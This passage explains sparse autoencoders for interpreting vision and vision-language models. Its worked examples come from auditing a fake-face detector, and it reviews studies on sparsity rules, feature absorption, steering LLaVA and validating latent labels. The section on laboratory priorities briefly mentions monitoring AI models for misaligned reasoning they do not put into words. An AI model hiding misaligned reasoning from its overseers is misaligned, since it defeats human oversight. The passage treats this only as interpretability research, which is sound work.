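Keeping only the largest latent reconstructs the activation (3, 1) as (3, 0), with a squared error of 1. Keeping the top two gives 3 × (1, 0) + 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.56, 2.08), which raises the squared error to 1.56² + 1.08² = 3.6. The error rises because the two directions overlap, so using their dot products as the latent values counts the same content twice.

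The encoder therefore has to learn its own weights. With weights of (1, −0.75) for soft edge and (0, 1.25) for eye texture, their values become 2.25 and 1.25. The −0.75 cancels what eye texture adds to the first number. Colour jump's value is still 1, so soft edge and eye texture are the top two, and the reconstruction is exact.

| Latents kept | Values | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
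| Soft edge | 3 | (3, 0) | 1 |
| Soft edge and eye texture, dot products | 3 and 2.6 | (4.56, 2.08) | 3.6 |
| Soft edge and eye texture, learned weights | 2.25 and 1.25 | (3, 1) | 0 |
| Soft edge and colour jump | 3 and 1 | (3, 1) | 0 |

The last two rows both rebuild the activation perfectly, but they give different explanations of it. Both describe a face with a soft edge, with odd eyes in one and a jump in colour in the other. The L1 penalty is lower for the description with odd eyes, because 2.25 + 1.25 is less than 3 + 1, but a smaller sum is hardly evidence of what the face looks like. Such ambiguity is less common when the directions are closer to right angles and fewer latents are active.

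### Other sparsity rules

The basic autoencoder combines the L1 penalty with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The penalty also shrinks latents that should be active. If the activation is (3, 0) and λ is 1, the loss with only the soft edge latent active is (3 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = 2.5 instead of 3.

TopK drops the penalty and fixes the number of active latents by keeping only the k largest values for each input. A latent with a positive score can therefore be set to zero because others scored higher, which Zhang and colleagues call rank interference. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, so a complicated patch can use more latents than a blank one. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and passes only values above it, unchanged.

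Matryoshka autoencoders nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to rebuild the activation by itself, which pushes broad concepts into the smallest dictionary. Matching pursuit picks the best-fitting direction, subtracts its contribution, and repeats with what is left. On (3, 1), it would first pick soft edge with a value of 3, leaving (0, 1), and then colour jump with a value of 1. So with the same dictionary and the same face, changing the sparsity rule can change the explanation from odd eyes to a colour jump.

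### Patches or whole images

Researchers must also choose which activations the autoencoder rebuilds. Many vision autoencoders use one vector per image, such as the classification token, while others use the vector of every patch. Training on patches gives a map of where in the image each latent is active. Chiaburu and colleagues take the latent's highest value across the patches as its value for the whole image.

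Sparse autoencoders trained on whole images tend to find different concepts from those trained on patches. According to *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2026), an image-level dictionary might contain "street", while a patch-level one might contain the cars and crosswalks in it. Benou and Riklin Raviv trained one of each on CLIP. The patch-level autoencoder had 8,192 latents, with about 12 active at a time, and the image-level one had 2,048, with about 64 active. They then learned a sparse set of links from the patch latents to the image latents and compared the links with a list of which parts belong to which kind of object, such as wings to birds. The links had an F1 score of 0.89, which combines the share of links that were correct with the share of correct links that were found. Counting which latents were active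 together scored 0.71.

Patch latents seem the better choice for detecting a seam at the jaw, but they have two drawbacks. First, attention mixes information between patches, so a latent that is active on the cheek may be responding to something in the hair. Second, in a Vision Transformer whose score comes from the classification token, the last layer's patch vectors don't affect the score. A latent from that layer cannot have caused the score, even if it matches a seam closely, so researchers looking for causes have to examine earlier layers. In a vision-language model, the patch vectors continue into the language model, so this second problem doesn't arise in the same form.

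### What the reconstruction leaves out

The difference between h and ĥ is part of what the detector computes, but no latent describes it. In the example, keeping only the soft edge latent leaves out (0, 1). The squared length of (3, 1) is 10 and the squared error is 1, so the reconstruction retains 90% by the usual measure. But if the detector's score depended only on the second number, the missing 10% would contain everything that affects the score. A faint trace of JPEG compression, for example, might make up only a small part of the activation but still determine the score.

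A direct way to measure the loss is to replace h with ĥ and run the rest of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a language model predict text as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought researchers tended to obscure this by reporting the change in prediction loss on a linear scale, where an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0 but is much worse. The interpretability researchers Leo Gao and Neel Nanda broadly agreed, though Nanda doubted that anyone could convert the damage into computing power very precisely.

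For a detector, the equivalent test is to rerun it on the reconstructions and count how many of its decisions change. If many change, the latents describe a somewhat different detector from the deployed one. A low count means the dictionary has kept the information behind the detector's decisions, but its latents may still be hard to interpret, since Chiaburu and colleagues found no correlation between reconstruction quality and interpretability.

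### Splitting and absorption

The number of latents affects what each one means. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several narrow latents where a smaller one had a single broad latent. One blur latent can therefore become three if a researcher chooses a larger dictionary, although a different random start can also cause this.

Feature absorption causes more trouble for an audit. A latent with a general meaning does not activate on some of the cases it should cover, because a more specific latent already represents the general content in those cases. The sparsity rule encourages this. Suppose one direction represents soft edges in general and another, at right angles to it, represents whatever is particular to hairlines. With one latent for each direction, reconstructing a soft hairline with a strength of 1 on each takes two latents, whose values add up to 2. A single latent pointing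 halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same activation with a value of √2, or about 1.41. This lowers the L1 penalty, or under TopK lets another latent be active, so training tends to produce the combined latent, and the general one no longer activates for hairlines.

Every image that activates the general latent contains a soft edge, so the missing hairlines can be found only by searching blurred faces that don't activate it. Matryoshka training should reduce absorption, because the smallest dictionary has no room for a separate hairline latent and its general latent has to cover hairlines too.

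Zhang and colleagues show that a sparse autoencoder cannot capture some concepts, however large its dictionary. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so a single latent can pick out blurred faces exactly only if a flat boundary separates them from all the sharp ones. Requiring several latents to be active together allows more complicated regions, but never one with a hole or a dent. If sharp faces lie between two groups of blurred ones, no such combination can include both groups and exclude the sharp faces.

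### Is a dictionary needed at all?

Because a dictionary brings so many complications, it is worth training only if individual neurons are too hard to interpret. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the view that they are, but now rejects it. Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier in which almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. In the October 2026 essay, Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the architecture, which overloaded the late layers, and to weak interpretability tools, which made those layers look worse, rather than to superposition. With ordinary architectural improvements, and the same network size and training data, 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons are easy to interpret.

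Superposition also implies that a network with too few neurons should mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes, and neurons in the small ones covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than unrelated ones. Cammarata also thinks there is an ordinary explanation for a famous circuit that seemed to store a car concept among unrelated dog neurons, because no later neuron uses that combination.

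The best evidence in favour of dictionaries also comes from InceptionV1. Researchers knew of curve-detecting neurons in its early layers, but the set had gaps at some angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found additional curve detectors that filled gaps, and that they split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. This is compatible with Cammarata's main result, which concerns an improved architecture. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy. Someone auditing a finished tumour detector can't change its architecture, so a dictionary may still be useful for older networks even if Cammarata is right about newer ones.

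In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by the AI company Anthropic) looks at what a neuron contributes instead of what triggers it. A neuron in a transformer adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running representation. An autoencoder's decoder has the same form, so a layer's neurons are already a kind of dictionary, with no reconstruction error and the same entries for every auditor. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they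 sampled. For example, one neuron promotes the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so it has unrelated triggers but a single output.

That is good evidence about outputs, but an audit for shortcuts must identify which inputs activate a neuron. A neuron that pushed a detector towards "fake" for both soft edges and missing JPEG traces would have the same effect on the output in each case, so a description of that effect would hide the shortcut. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

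Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of one language model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They kept 320 neurons at each layer, and they accept that some neurons are polysemantic. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token grew about twentyfold. Even if every neuron had a clear label, a list of 320 for each layer would be a poor explanation for a content moderator. A dozen latents are easier to read, but they miss whatever the reconstruction leaves out.

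testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether Goodfire's results also hold on gibberish, jailbreaks and other unusual text. The question applies just as much to dictionaries, and for a fake-face detector the unusual inputs would be images from a new generator.

### The laboratories' priorities

Two of the laboratories that did most to develop these methods have moved away from trying to decompose whole models. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months,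 such as monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

Neither laboratory's change of direction settles the argument about neurons, and sparse autoencoders remain in use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says they have taught researchers a great deal, but that their outputs are still complex and need interpretation. A month later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented a new variant of the sparse autoencoder.

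Nanda and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest method and adding complexity only when it fails. For an auditor who already suspects boundary blur, the simplest method is a linear probe. But a probe can't find a cue that nobody has thought to label, so a dictionary is more useful in that case.

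## What sparse features have shown about vision-language models

Since early 2025, researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on many of the best-known open vision models. They report that latents are easier to interpret than neurons, that editing a latent can change a model's answers, and that a few latents respond to both pictures and words. The images in these studies mostly show animals, household objects and everyday scenes, so the results are about the method rather than any particular detector. Most of the evidence concerns the claims of meaning and use, and much less concerns stability and transfer.

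### How alike are a latent's images?

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced the MonoSemanticity score, which measures how alike the images that activate a latent are. A monosemantic latent responds to one concept only, so its images should resemble each other. To measure resemblance, the score uses a separate image model, DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions. DINOv2 converts each image into a vector, and s is the cosine similarity between the vectors of two images. If a is the latent's activation on an image, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, then

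MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. Pairs that activate the latent strongly therefore count most.

Suppose two photographs of koalas have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to a photograph of a hockey match. A latent that activates at 1 and 0.8 on the koalas and at 0.1 on the hockey match scores 0.75. If it activated at 0.9 on the hockey match, it would score 0.36.

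Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement. They showed people the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set's images looked more alike and more focused on the same thing. Across 1,000 such pairs, the majority of three answers agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6%, close to chance, for pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% for pairs whose scores differed by 0.8 or more.

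The autoencoders in the main experiments rebuilt activations from CLIP on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. In every layer tested, the best neuron scored 0.01. In CLIP's last layer, the best latent scored 0.82 in a Matryoshka dictionary as wide as the layer, and 1.00 in one 64 times as wide. But the best score among tens of thousands of latents is weak evidence of how the rest score. According to an earlier 2025 version of the paper, the average latent in that layer scored 0.16 at the original width, 0.23 at four times the width and 0.13 at 64 times. A very wide dictionary contains more high-scoring latents, but they make up a smaller share of it.

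Allowing fewer active latents raises the average score and worsens the reconstruction:

| Active latents per image | Share of variance rebuilt | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 | 0.69 |

An auditor who picks the dictionary with the cleanest latents may therefore be picking the one that leaves out most of what the model computes.

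The score partly supports the claim that a latent has a particular meaning, because it is evidence that the images that activate it have something in common. It can't identify what they share, so it can't be used to tell whether a "blur" latent responds to the soft edge or to the colour jump beside it.

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) compared latents with existing human-defined categories from ImageNet. These categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a tree, with corgis under dogs and dogs under animals. For each latent, they listed the categories that activate it and found the smallest WordNet group containing all of them. The latent's coverage is the share of the ImageNet categories in that group that activate it. If grey whales and killer whales are the only whales in ImageNet,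 a latent that responds only to those two has a coverage of 2/2 = 1. If it also responded to warships, the smallest common group would be much larger and the coverage would fall towards 0.

Of the 491,520 latents across all 40 layers of a DINOv2 model, 479 had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the model's own units. The 479 included latents for woodwind instruments and for sharks and rays. This is good evidence that the dictionaries contain real categories, but only about one latent in a thousand reached that coverage. The test would also miss many useful latents, because WordNet's animals and objects don't include groups like "things with a blurred edge".

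### Changing LLaVA's answers

Neither measure shows whether a model uses its latents, so Pach and colleagues also edited latents inside LLaVA, a vision-language model that feeds CLIP's patch vectors into a language model. They put an autoencoder between CLIP and the language model, set one latent to a chosen value in every patch, and passed the reconstruction to the unchanged language model. In one example, they gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised a latent for pencils, the poem first took on the attributes of a pencil and eventually mentioned only pencils.

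They then compared 100 latents with difference-in-means, which finds a direction by subtracting the average activation without a concept from the average with it. Another language model judged the results. Raising a latent put its concept into 48.7% of answers, compared with 53.1% for difference-in-means, but LLaVA still did what the prompt asked in about 86% of cases, compared with 66% for difference-in-means. Setting the latent below zero removed the concept from 64.4% of descriptions, almost the same rate as difference-in-means. LLaVA still described unrelated images correctly in 81.4% of cases, compared with 38.7% for difference-in-means.

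After an edit, a model that still describes unrelated images correctly may describe the rest of the edited image wrongly. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) used this steering method as a baseline for their own and tried to remove one object from the description of each of 100 photographs. The object disappeared from 95 descriptions, but 84 of those also gained details that weren't in the photograph.

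These experiments show that LLaVA's answers respond to the latents' directions. They are weaker evidence that an ordinary answer depends on a latent, because they often set latents to extreme values, such as negative ones, which latents in these autoencoders never take on their own. Pach and colleagues also report that some latents have no clear effect, and that a golden retriever latent can make LLaVA mention any kind of dog. A label can therefore fit the images that activate a latent but be too narrow to describe the latent's effect on the output.

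### Comparing and editing vision models

Passing on only the reconstruction creates another problem, since the answer may change because of what the autoencoder left out. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, avoid this by adding the reconstruction error back. They encode an activation h, record the error e = h − ĥ, change one latent from z to z′, decode the result and add e. Everything except the edited latent cancels out, leaving

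h′ = h + (z′ − z)d

where d is the latent's direction. In the earlier example, where the soft edge latent alone rebuilt (3, 1) as (3, 0), setting that latent to zero and adding the error back gives (0, 1), so the colour jump survives the edit. Without the error term the result would be (0, 0), and an auditor might credit the soft edge with an effect that belonged to the colour.

Stevens and colleagues used this edit on a bird classifier built on CLIP. They selected the wing in a photograph of a blue jay and found a latent that also activated on blue feathers in other images. When they suppressed it, the classifier's answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. In a second experiment, a DINOv2 model labelled each part of a beach scene. Suppressing a sand latent in every patch changed the labels of the sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water", with no meaningful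 change elsewhere.

The blue jay result is evidence both that the label "blue feathers" is accurate and that the model uses the latent, because the label predicts which species should replace the blue jay. If the latent responded to wings in general, there would be no reason to expect a nutcracker. However, the researchers selected the examples by hand, so the evidence gives no estimate of how often such predictions come true. An auditor would need that rate, along with the rate for randomly chosen latents of similar strength.

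Stevens and colleagues also used latents to compare CLIP, which learned from images with captions, with DINOv2. One CLIP latent responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest DINOv2 latent also responded to Brazilian images, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps. Another CLIP latent responded to crashed cars, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes, but no single DINOv2 latent responded to all of these.

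They conclude that training with language produces more abstract concepts. That is plausible, but CLIP and DINOv2 also learned from different images. Failing to find a Brazil latent in one dictionary also doesn't prove that DINOv2 lacks the concept, since another training run or a wider dictionary might include one. Likewise, failing to find a "file format" latent would be weak evidence that a detector ignores file formats. The crash latent offers a little evidence of transfer, because it kept its apparent meaning from photographs to cartoons.

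Olson and colleagues edited latents in the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. Their autoencoder reconstructed activations of the model's text encoder, so the latents concern words in the prompt rather than anything in a picture. When they amplified a latent for an attribute such as "elderly", the resulting images had an average CLIP similarity of 0.228 to the prompt with the attribute added. Their similarity to the original prompt was 0.216, compared with 0.264 for unedited images. The edits therefore moved the images towards the attribute but also away from the original prompt.

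### Do pictures and words share latents?

If the same latent responded to a photograph of an excavator and to the word "excavator", an auditor could use the text to check the latent's label. Shared latents might also help trace how a vision-language model gets from an image to a written warning.

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, looked for sparse features in CLIP and three similar models. Each model represents a whole image or caption as a single vector, called an embedding. They trained autoencoders on 600,000 embeddings from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. Each feature an autoencoder learns, or latent, has a modality score, which is its average activation on images divided by the sum of its average activations on images and on text. A score of 0.5 means the latent responds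 equally to both. In all four models, almost every latent responded nearly exclusively to either images or text.

CLIP can still match pictures with captions because separate latents can have overlapping directions. Suppose an image's embedding is a sum of directions dᵢ with values zᵢ, and a caption's is a sum of directions dⱼ with values wⱼ. Their dot product, which CLIP uses to compare them, is

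Σᵢⱼ zᵢwⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ)

An image latent for dogs and a text latent for "dog" raise the match between an image and a caption whenever both are active and their directions overlap. Papadimitriou and colleagues call the pair's average contribution, over matching images and captions, its bridge score. If the product of the two activations, zᵢwⱼ, averages 0.5 and the overlap is 0.4, the bridge score is 0.2. Two latents that always occur together score 0 if their directions are at right angles. The bridge score can suggest which text latent corresponds to an image latent, but it measures an association in captioned photographs, so it can also link an image latent for grass to a text latent for "cow".

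This study is unusual in testing stability. Across five training runs with different random starts, the average similarity between matched latents was only 0.16, but it was 0.92 for the 512 most active of the 4,096 latents, which accounted for about 99% of all activation. Common concepts therefore seem to be repeatable, but a trace that appears in a small share of forgeries could easily be represented by one of the unstable latents.

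Models that generate text process image patches and text in the same layers, so latents shared between the two might be more common in these models. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, examined the first 5,000 of about 131,000 latents from one layer of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. For each latent, a larger model proposed one label from the images that activated it most and another from the text. Lanza and colleagues classed a latent as multimodal if the similarity between its two labels was above 0.8. They found 2,291 textual, 470 visual and 132 multimodal latents.

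The count of 132 depends heavily on the threshold, and would be 223 at 0.7 and 23 at 0.9. The labelling model was also given the accompanying text when it labelled images, and the images when it labelled text. This context probably improved its labels, but it may also have made the two labels agree for reasons unrelated to the latent. To test whether the model uses the latents, Lanza and colleagues raised three of them to nearly 20 times the average activation and read the stories that the model then wrote. This test is too small to compare the three kinds.

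Olson and colleagues found more overlap in an older LLaVA model. They asked it to define a clock, then separately to describe a picture of one, and many of the same latents were active both times. However, they measured the latents while LLaVA was writing its answers, so the overlap could come from the word "clock" appearing in both. It doesn't show that the image patches activated the same latents as the text.

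Even when images and text share one dictionary, its latents tend to be less clean for images. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained such a dictionary on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At layer 15, the average MonoSemanticity score was 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. In one image, a latent for a park bench was also active on the grass.

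Their remedy is to group neighbouring patches that attend to each other, then train the autoencoder so that each latent covers a whole group and different groups use different latents. At layer 15, this raised the average overlap between latents and coherent image regions from 0.516 to 0.594. The method suits objects such as benches better than image-wide cues such as JPEG traces, because pushing different regions to use different latents might split up or hide those cues.

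### Borrowing labels from a language model

Somebody still has to label the visual latents, whereas public collections already hold labelled latents for several language models. Kravets and colleagues developed a method called VISTA to reuse those labels for images. They start with an image encoder and a language model, both of which stay fixed, and train only the projector, a matrix that converts patch vectors into the language model's format. Normally, training adjusts the projector only to make correct answers more probable. VISTA adds a second term:

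loss = answer loss + average of ‖v − v̂‖²

v is a patch's vector at some layer of the language model, and v̂ is its reconstruction by an autoencoder trained only on text. The second term is small only if the projector represents images using directions that already have labels from text.

Kravets and colleagues measured how often at least one of a layer's three most active latents had a label that described something in the image, as judged by another language model. VISTA roughly tripled this rate with DINOv2 as the encoder and Gemma-2-2B as the language model. The rate was similar on 500 images from a collection unlike the training photographs, which is some evidence that the labels transfer.

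The patch that activated a latent most lay inside the box around the matching object in 93% of cases with DINOv2, but in only 20% with CLIP. So a map of where a CLIP latent is active can be a poor guide to where the object is.

Kravets and colleagues tested text latents by subtracting or adding a latent's direction in the image patches covering an object. They gave each edit 2 points if it changed the object without adding invented details, 1 if it changed the object but added such details, and 0 if it failed. With DINOv2, the average score was 1.43 for removing objects and 1.46 for replacing them, compared with 1.06 and 0.99 for the best methods based on visual latents. Removal still added invented details in 49 of 100 images. For example, after they removed a cat from a couch, the model's description included a person sitting there. In another example, adding "danger" to a dog changed the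 model's answer from yes to no on whether the dog was safe to approach.

The control experiment matters most for auditing an existing model. When Kravets and colleagues trained the projector without the extra term, the same edits with DINOv2 scored 0.22 for removal and 0.06 for replacement. Visual vectors fit the text dictionary only in the later layers of the Gemma models, and in no layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B. An auditor therefore can't assume that labels from text apply to the images in an ordinary vision-language model.

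VISTA makes the labels fit by changing the model, so its explanations describe the retrained model, not the one already in service. It is better suited to a detector engineers have yet to build, although it slightly lowered performance on most benchmarks for the smallest language model. It is also limited to concepts in the text dictionary, and Kravets and colleagues warn that rare concepts may activate broader, less precise latents. A text dictionary probably has a latent for excavators, but its closest match for a blurred face boundary may be a general latent for blur.

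## Testing whether a feature means what its label says

Researchers usually name a latent from the images that activate it most. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes one latent whose top images shared a white throat and black eyes. This method is quick, but the top images may share several properties when only one of those properties activates the latent. They also give no information about the thousands of images that activate the latent less.

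In the fake-face example, a soft edge and a jump in colour at the jaw may appear together in all of a latent's top images. If the same face-swap tool made all those images, more images from that tool won't help tell the two cues apart.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that activates only on pets. The test set has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

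| Label | Activating images that fit the label | Images fitting the label that activate the unit | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Animal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |

Asking people whether a unit's top images fit its label measures only the share of activating images that fit. If a unit activates only for dogs and cats, the label "animal" gets a perfect score, although bears, monkeys and flamingos don't activate the unit. Generating new images from the label and checking whether they activate the unit favors labels that are too narrow. "Dog" gets a perfect score because the generated images include no cats. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of images that both activate the unit and fit the label by the number that do either, so only "pet" gets a perfect score.

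Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such measures on units from vision and language models. They took the correct concept labels for a unit and either deleted half of them at random or added an equal number of false ones. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases, but only five did so reliably: F1, IoU, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

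AUROC failed, mainly because of rare concepts. Suppose a latent activates on 10 images out of 10,000, and its label fits those 10 and 10 others. The latent doesn't activate on half of the images that fit the label, but the AUROC for predicting activation from the label falls only from 1 to 0.9995, while F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. Latents in a sparse autoencoder are designed to activate rarely, so this problem matters more for them than for most neurons.

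To save effort, researchers often test a label on a sample made up half of the images that activate the unit most and half of random ones. With this sample, correlation fell for only 60% of units after the false labels were added, compared with over 99% with ordinary sampling. So the choice of sample alone can keep a test from detecting a label that is too broad, such as "blur" for a latent that responds only to blur at the jaw.

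### Where a latent activates, and why

People and language models also tend to label a latent by what appears in its most active patches. Because attention mixes information between patches, the cause of the activation may be elsewhere in the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) introduces Causal Feature Explanation, a method for finding that cause. It traces a latent's activation at one patch back through the autoencoder's encoder and the vision transformer, and gives each patch of the input image a share of the activation, much as a heat map does for a class score. The patches with the largest shares form the latent's effective receptive field.

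In one photograph, a latent labelled "Despair" was most active on a patch of floor in the background, so someone labelling it from that patch would have called it "floor". Causal Feature Explanation traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. According to Han and colleagues, this latent activates only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face.

The researchers checked these explanations with the insertion test from heat-map research. They added patches to a blank image and measured how quickly the latent's activation returned, instead of a class score. Patches ranked by Causal Feature Explanation restored the activation much faster than patches ranked by the latent's own activation. The researchers also inspected 100 latents in each layer of CLIP by hand. Mismatches between the patches where a latent was active and the patches that caused the activation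 were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, where they affected about 14% of latents.

The 14% figure depends on subjective judgements about which maps disagree. A few patches on a blank canvas are also unlike any normal photograph. Like a heat map, the method can't separate two cues in the same place.

A simpler experiment in *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) supports the main finding without using an attribution method. It compares two crops of the same image, one shifted diagonally by a single patch. Where the crops overlap, the patches have identical pixels, and only their positions and a thin strip of surroundings differ. A latent that responds to a patch's content should therefore activate on the same content in both crops.

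For each latent, Ro and colleagues measured how far the activation moved relative to the content, divided that distance by the overlap's diagonal, and averaged the result over five images. For example, if the overlap is 13 × 13 patches and all the activation moves three patches across and four down, the score is 5/18.4, or 0.27. In the three CLIP models tested, most latents had low scores, but a separate group had high ones. They interpret the latents in this group as carrying information about the whole image. Auditors could run the same check before trusting a label based on location, since it needs only two passes through the model per image.

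### Asking a model to describe a latent

Another way to get a label is to activate the latent artificially and ask a vision-language model what it sees. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, give the model a blank white image. At one layer of the vision encoder, they add the latent's direction d, multiplied by a strength α, to the vector h of every patch:

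h′ = h + αd

They then ask the language model to describe the highlighted element in the image. The image is empty, so any specific description should come from the added direction. This method doesn't need a collection of images, and there is no recurring background or foreground to distort the label.

Steering helps most with labeling latents for backgrounds. One latent was labeled "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" from its top images, but steering produced a description of thin, intertwining branches with dark berries. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 latents whose labels from the two methods differed most in how well they matched the active regions. In over 40% of them, the label based on top images with a heat map named an animal, while the label from steering described a background.

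However, steering alone usually gave worse labels. Each label was scored by generating images from it and calculating how often a generated image activated the latent more than a random photograph did. For a middle layer of the vision encoder in Google's Gemma 3, this measure, the AUROC, was 0.675 for steering and 0.791 for top images with a heat map. Steering while the model processed the top images raised it to 0.838. Because the test generates images from the label, it probably favours labels that are too narrow, for the reason Oikarinen and colleagues give.

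In a control experiment on 1,000 latents, random directions of the same strength had an AUROC of 0.44, compared with 0.69 for the real ones, so the descriptions do depend on the latent, though not only on it. The largest Gemma 3 model, which produced the best steering labels overall, described a stylised bird in flight when given the blank image without steering, while two smaller models correctly described an empty white space. An auditor should therefore record the model's description of the unsteered image before interpreting its labels.

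Steering also shows how a language model responds to a direction, which can differ from what activates the latent in ordinary images. For example, the golden retriever latent made LLaVA mention any kind of dog. In practice, steering may be most useful as a check on labels from top images. Those labels scored better on generated images when the steering label had a similar meaning, so disagreement between the two is a reason to look more closely.

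### Predicting activations from the label

If a label is right, someone who knows only the label should be able to predict where the latent will activate. Researchers on language models turned this idea into an automated interpretability score, and Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on patch vectors.
2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a vision-language model write a caption for each square.
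3. Give a language model the captions from five of the latent's top images, with the latent's activation on each square from 0 to 10, and ask what concept they have in common.
4. Give the language model that concept and captions from ten new images, five highly activating and five random, and ask it to predict the activation on each square.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

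A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means they are no better than guesses. In one example, the model labeled a latent as responding to green vegetation, and its predictions scored 0.76. But one of the squares it was given before writing the label showed a blue and white sky, with an activation of 6 out of 10. So even a high-scoring label can leave out something that activates the latent.

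Chiaburu and colleagues calculated the score for all 27 combinations of three image collections, three vision models and three types of autoencoder. R² is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reconstructs.

| Type of autoencoder | Share of latents active at once | R² | Mean interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | about 50% | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
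| TopK | about 20% | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.89 to 0.99 | 0.28 to 0.43 |

All 27 autoencoders rebuilt the activations well, but the best mean score was only 0.43. This is good evidence that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee latents that people can describe. It is weaker evidence about sparse autoencoders in general, because two of the three types were hardly sparse. For example, a TopK autoencoder with 12,288 latents and 20% of them active uses about 2,500 latents for each patch, whereas many of the studies in the previous section used a few dozen or fewer. The only clearly sparse type had the highest scores.

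Incomplete captions may explain some of the low scores. If the captions omit the property that activates a latent, the language model can't identify that property or use it to make predictions. This would be a serious problem for a fake-face detector, because captions that describe shapes, textures and colours are unlikely to include traces of JPEG compression. The captions do contain useful information, since the mean score in one configuration fell from 0.35 to −0.01 when Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled them between squares.

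The researchers also compared the automated score with human performance. Sixteen people studied two latents, one for branches and one for water, and predicted their activations on new images. The language model's predictions were more accurate than the people's on both latents. Across 14 images, the language model's scores and the people's correlated at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be anywhere from weak to very strong. Two latents with obvious meanings are also a poor guide to thousands of others.

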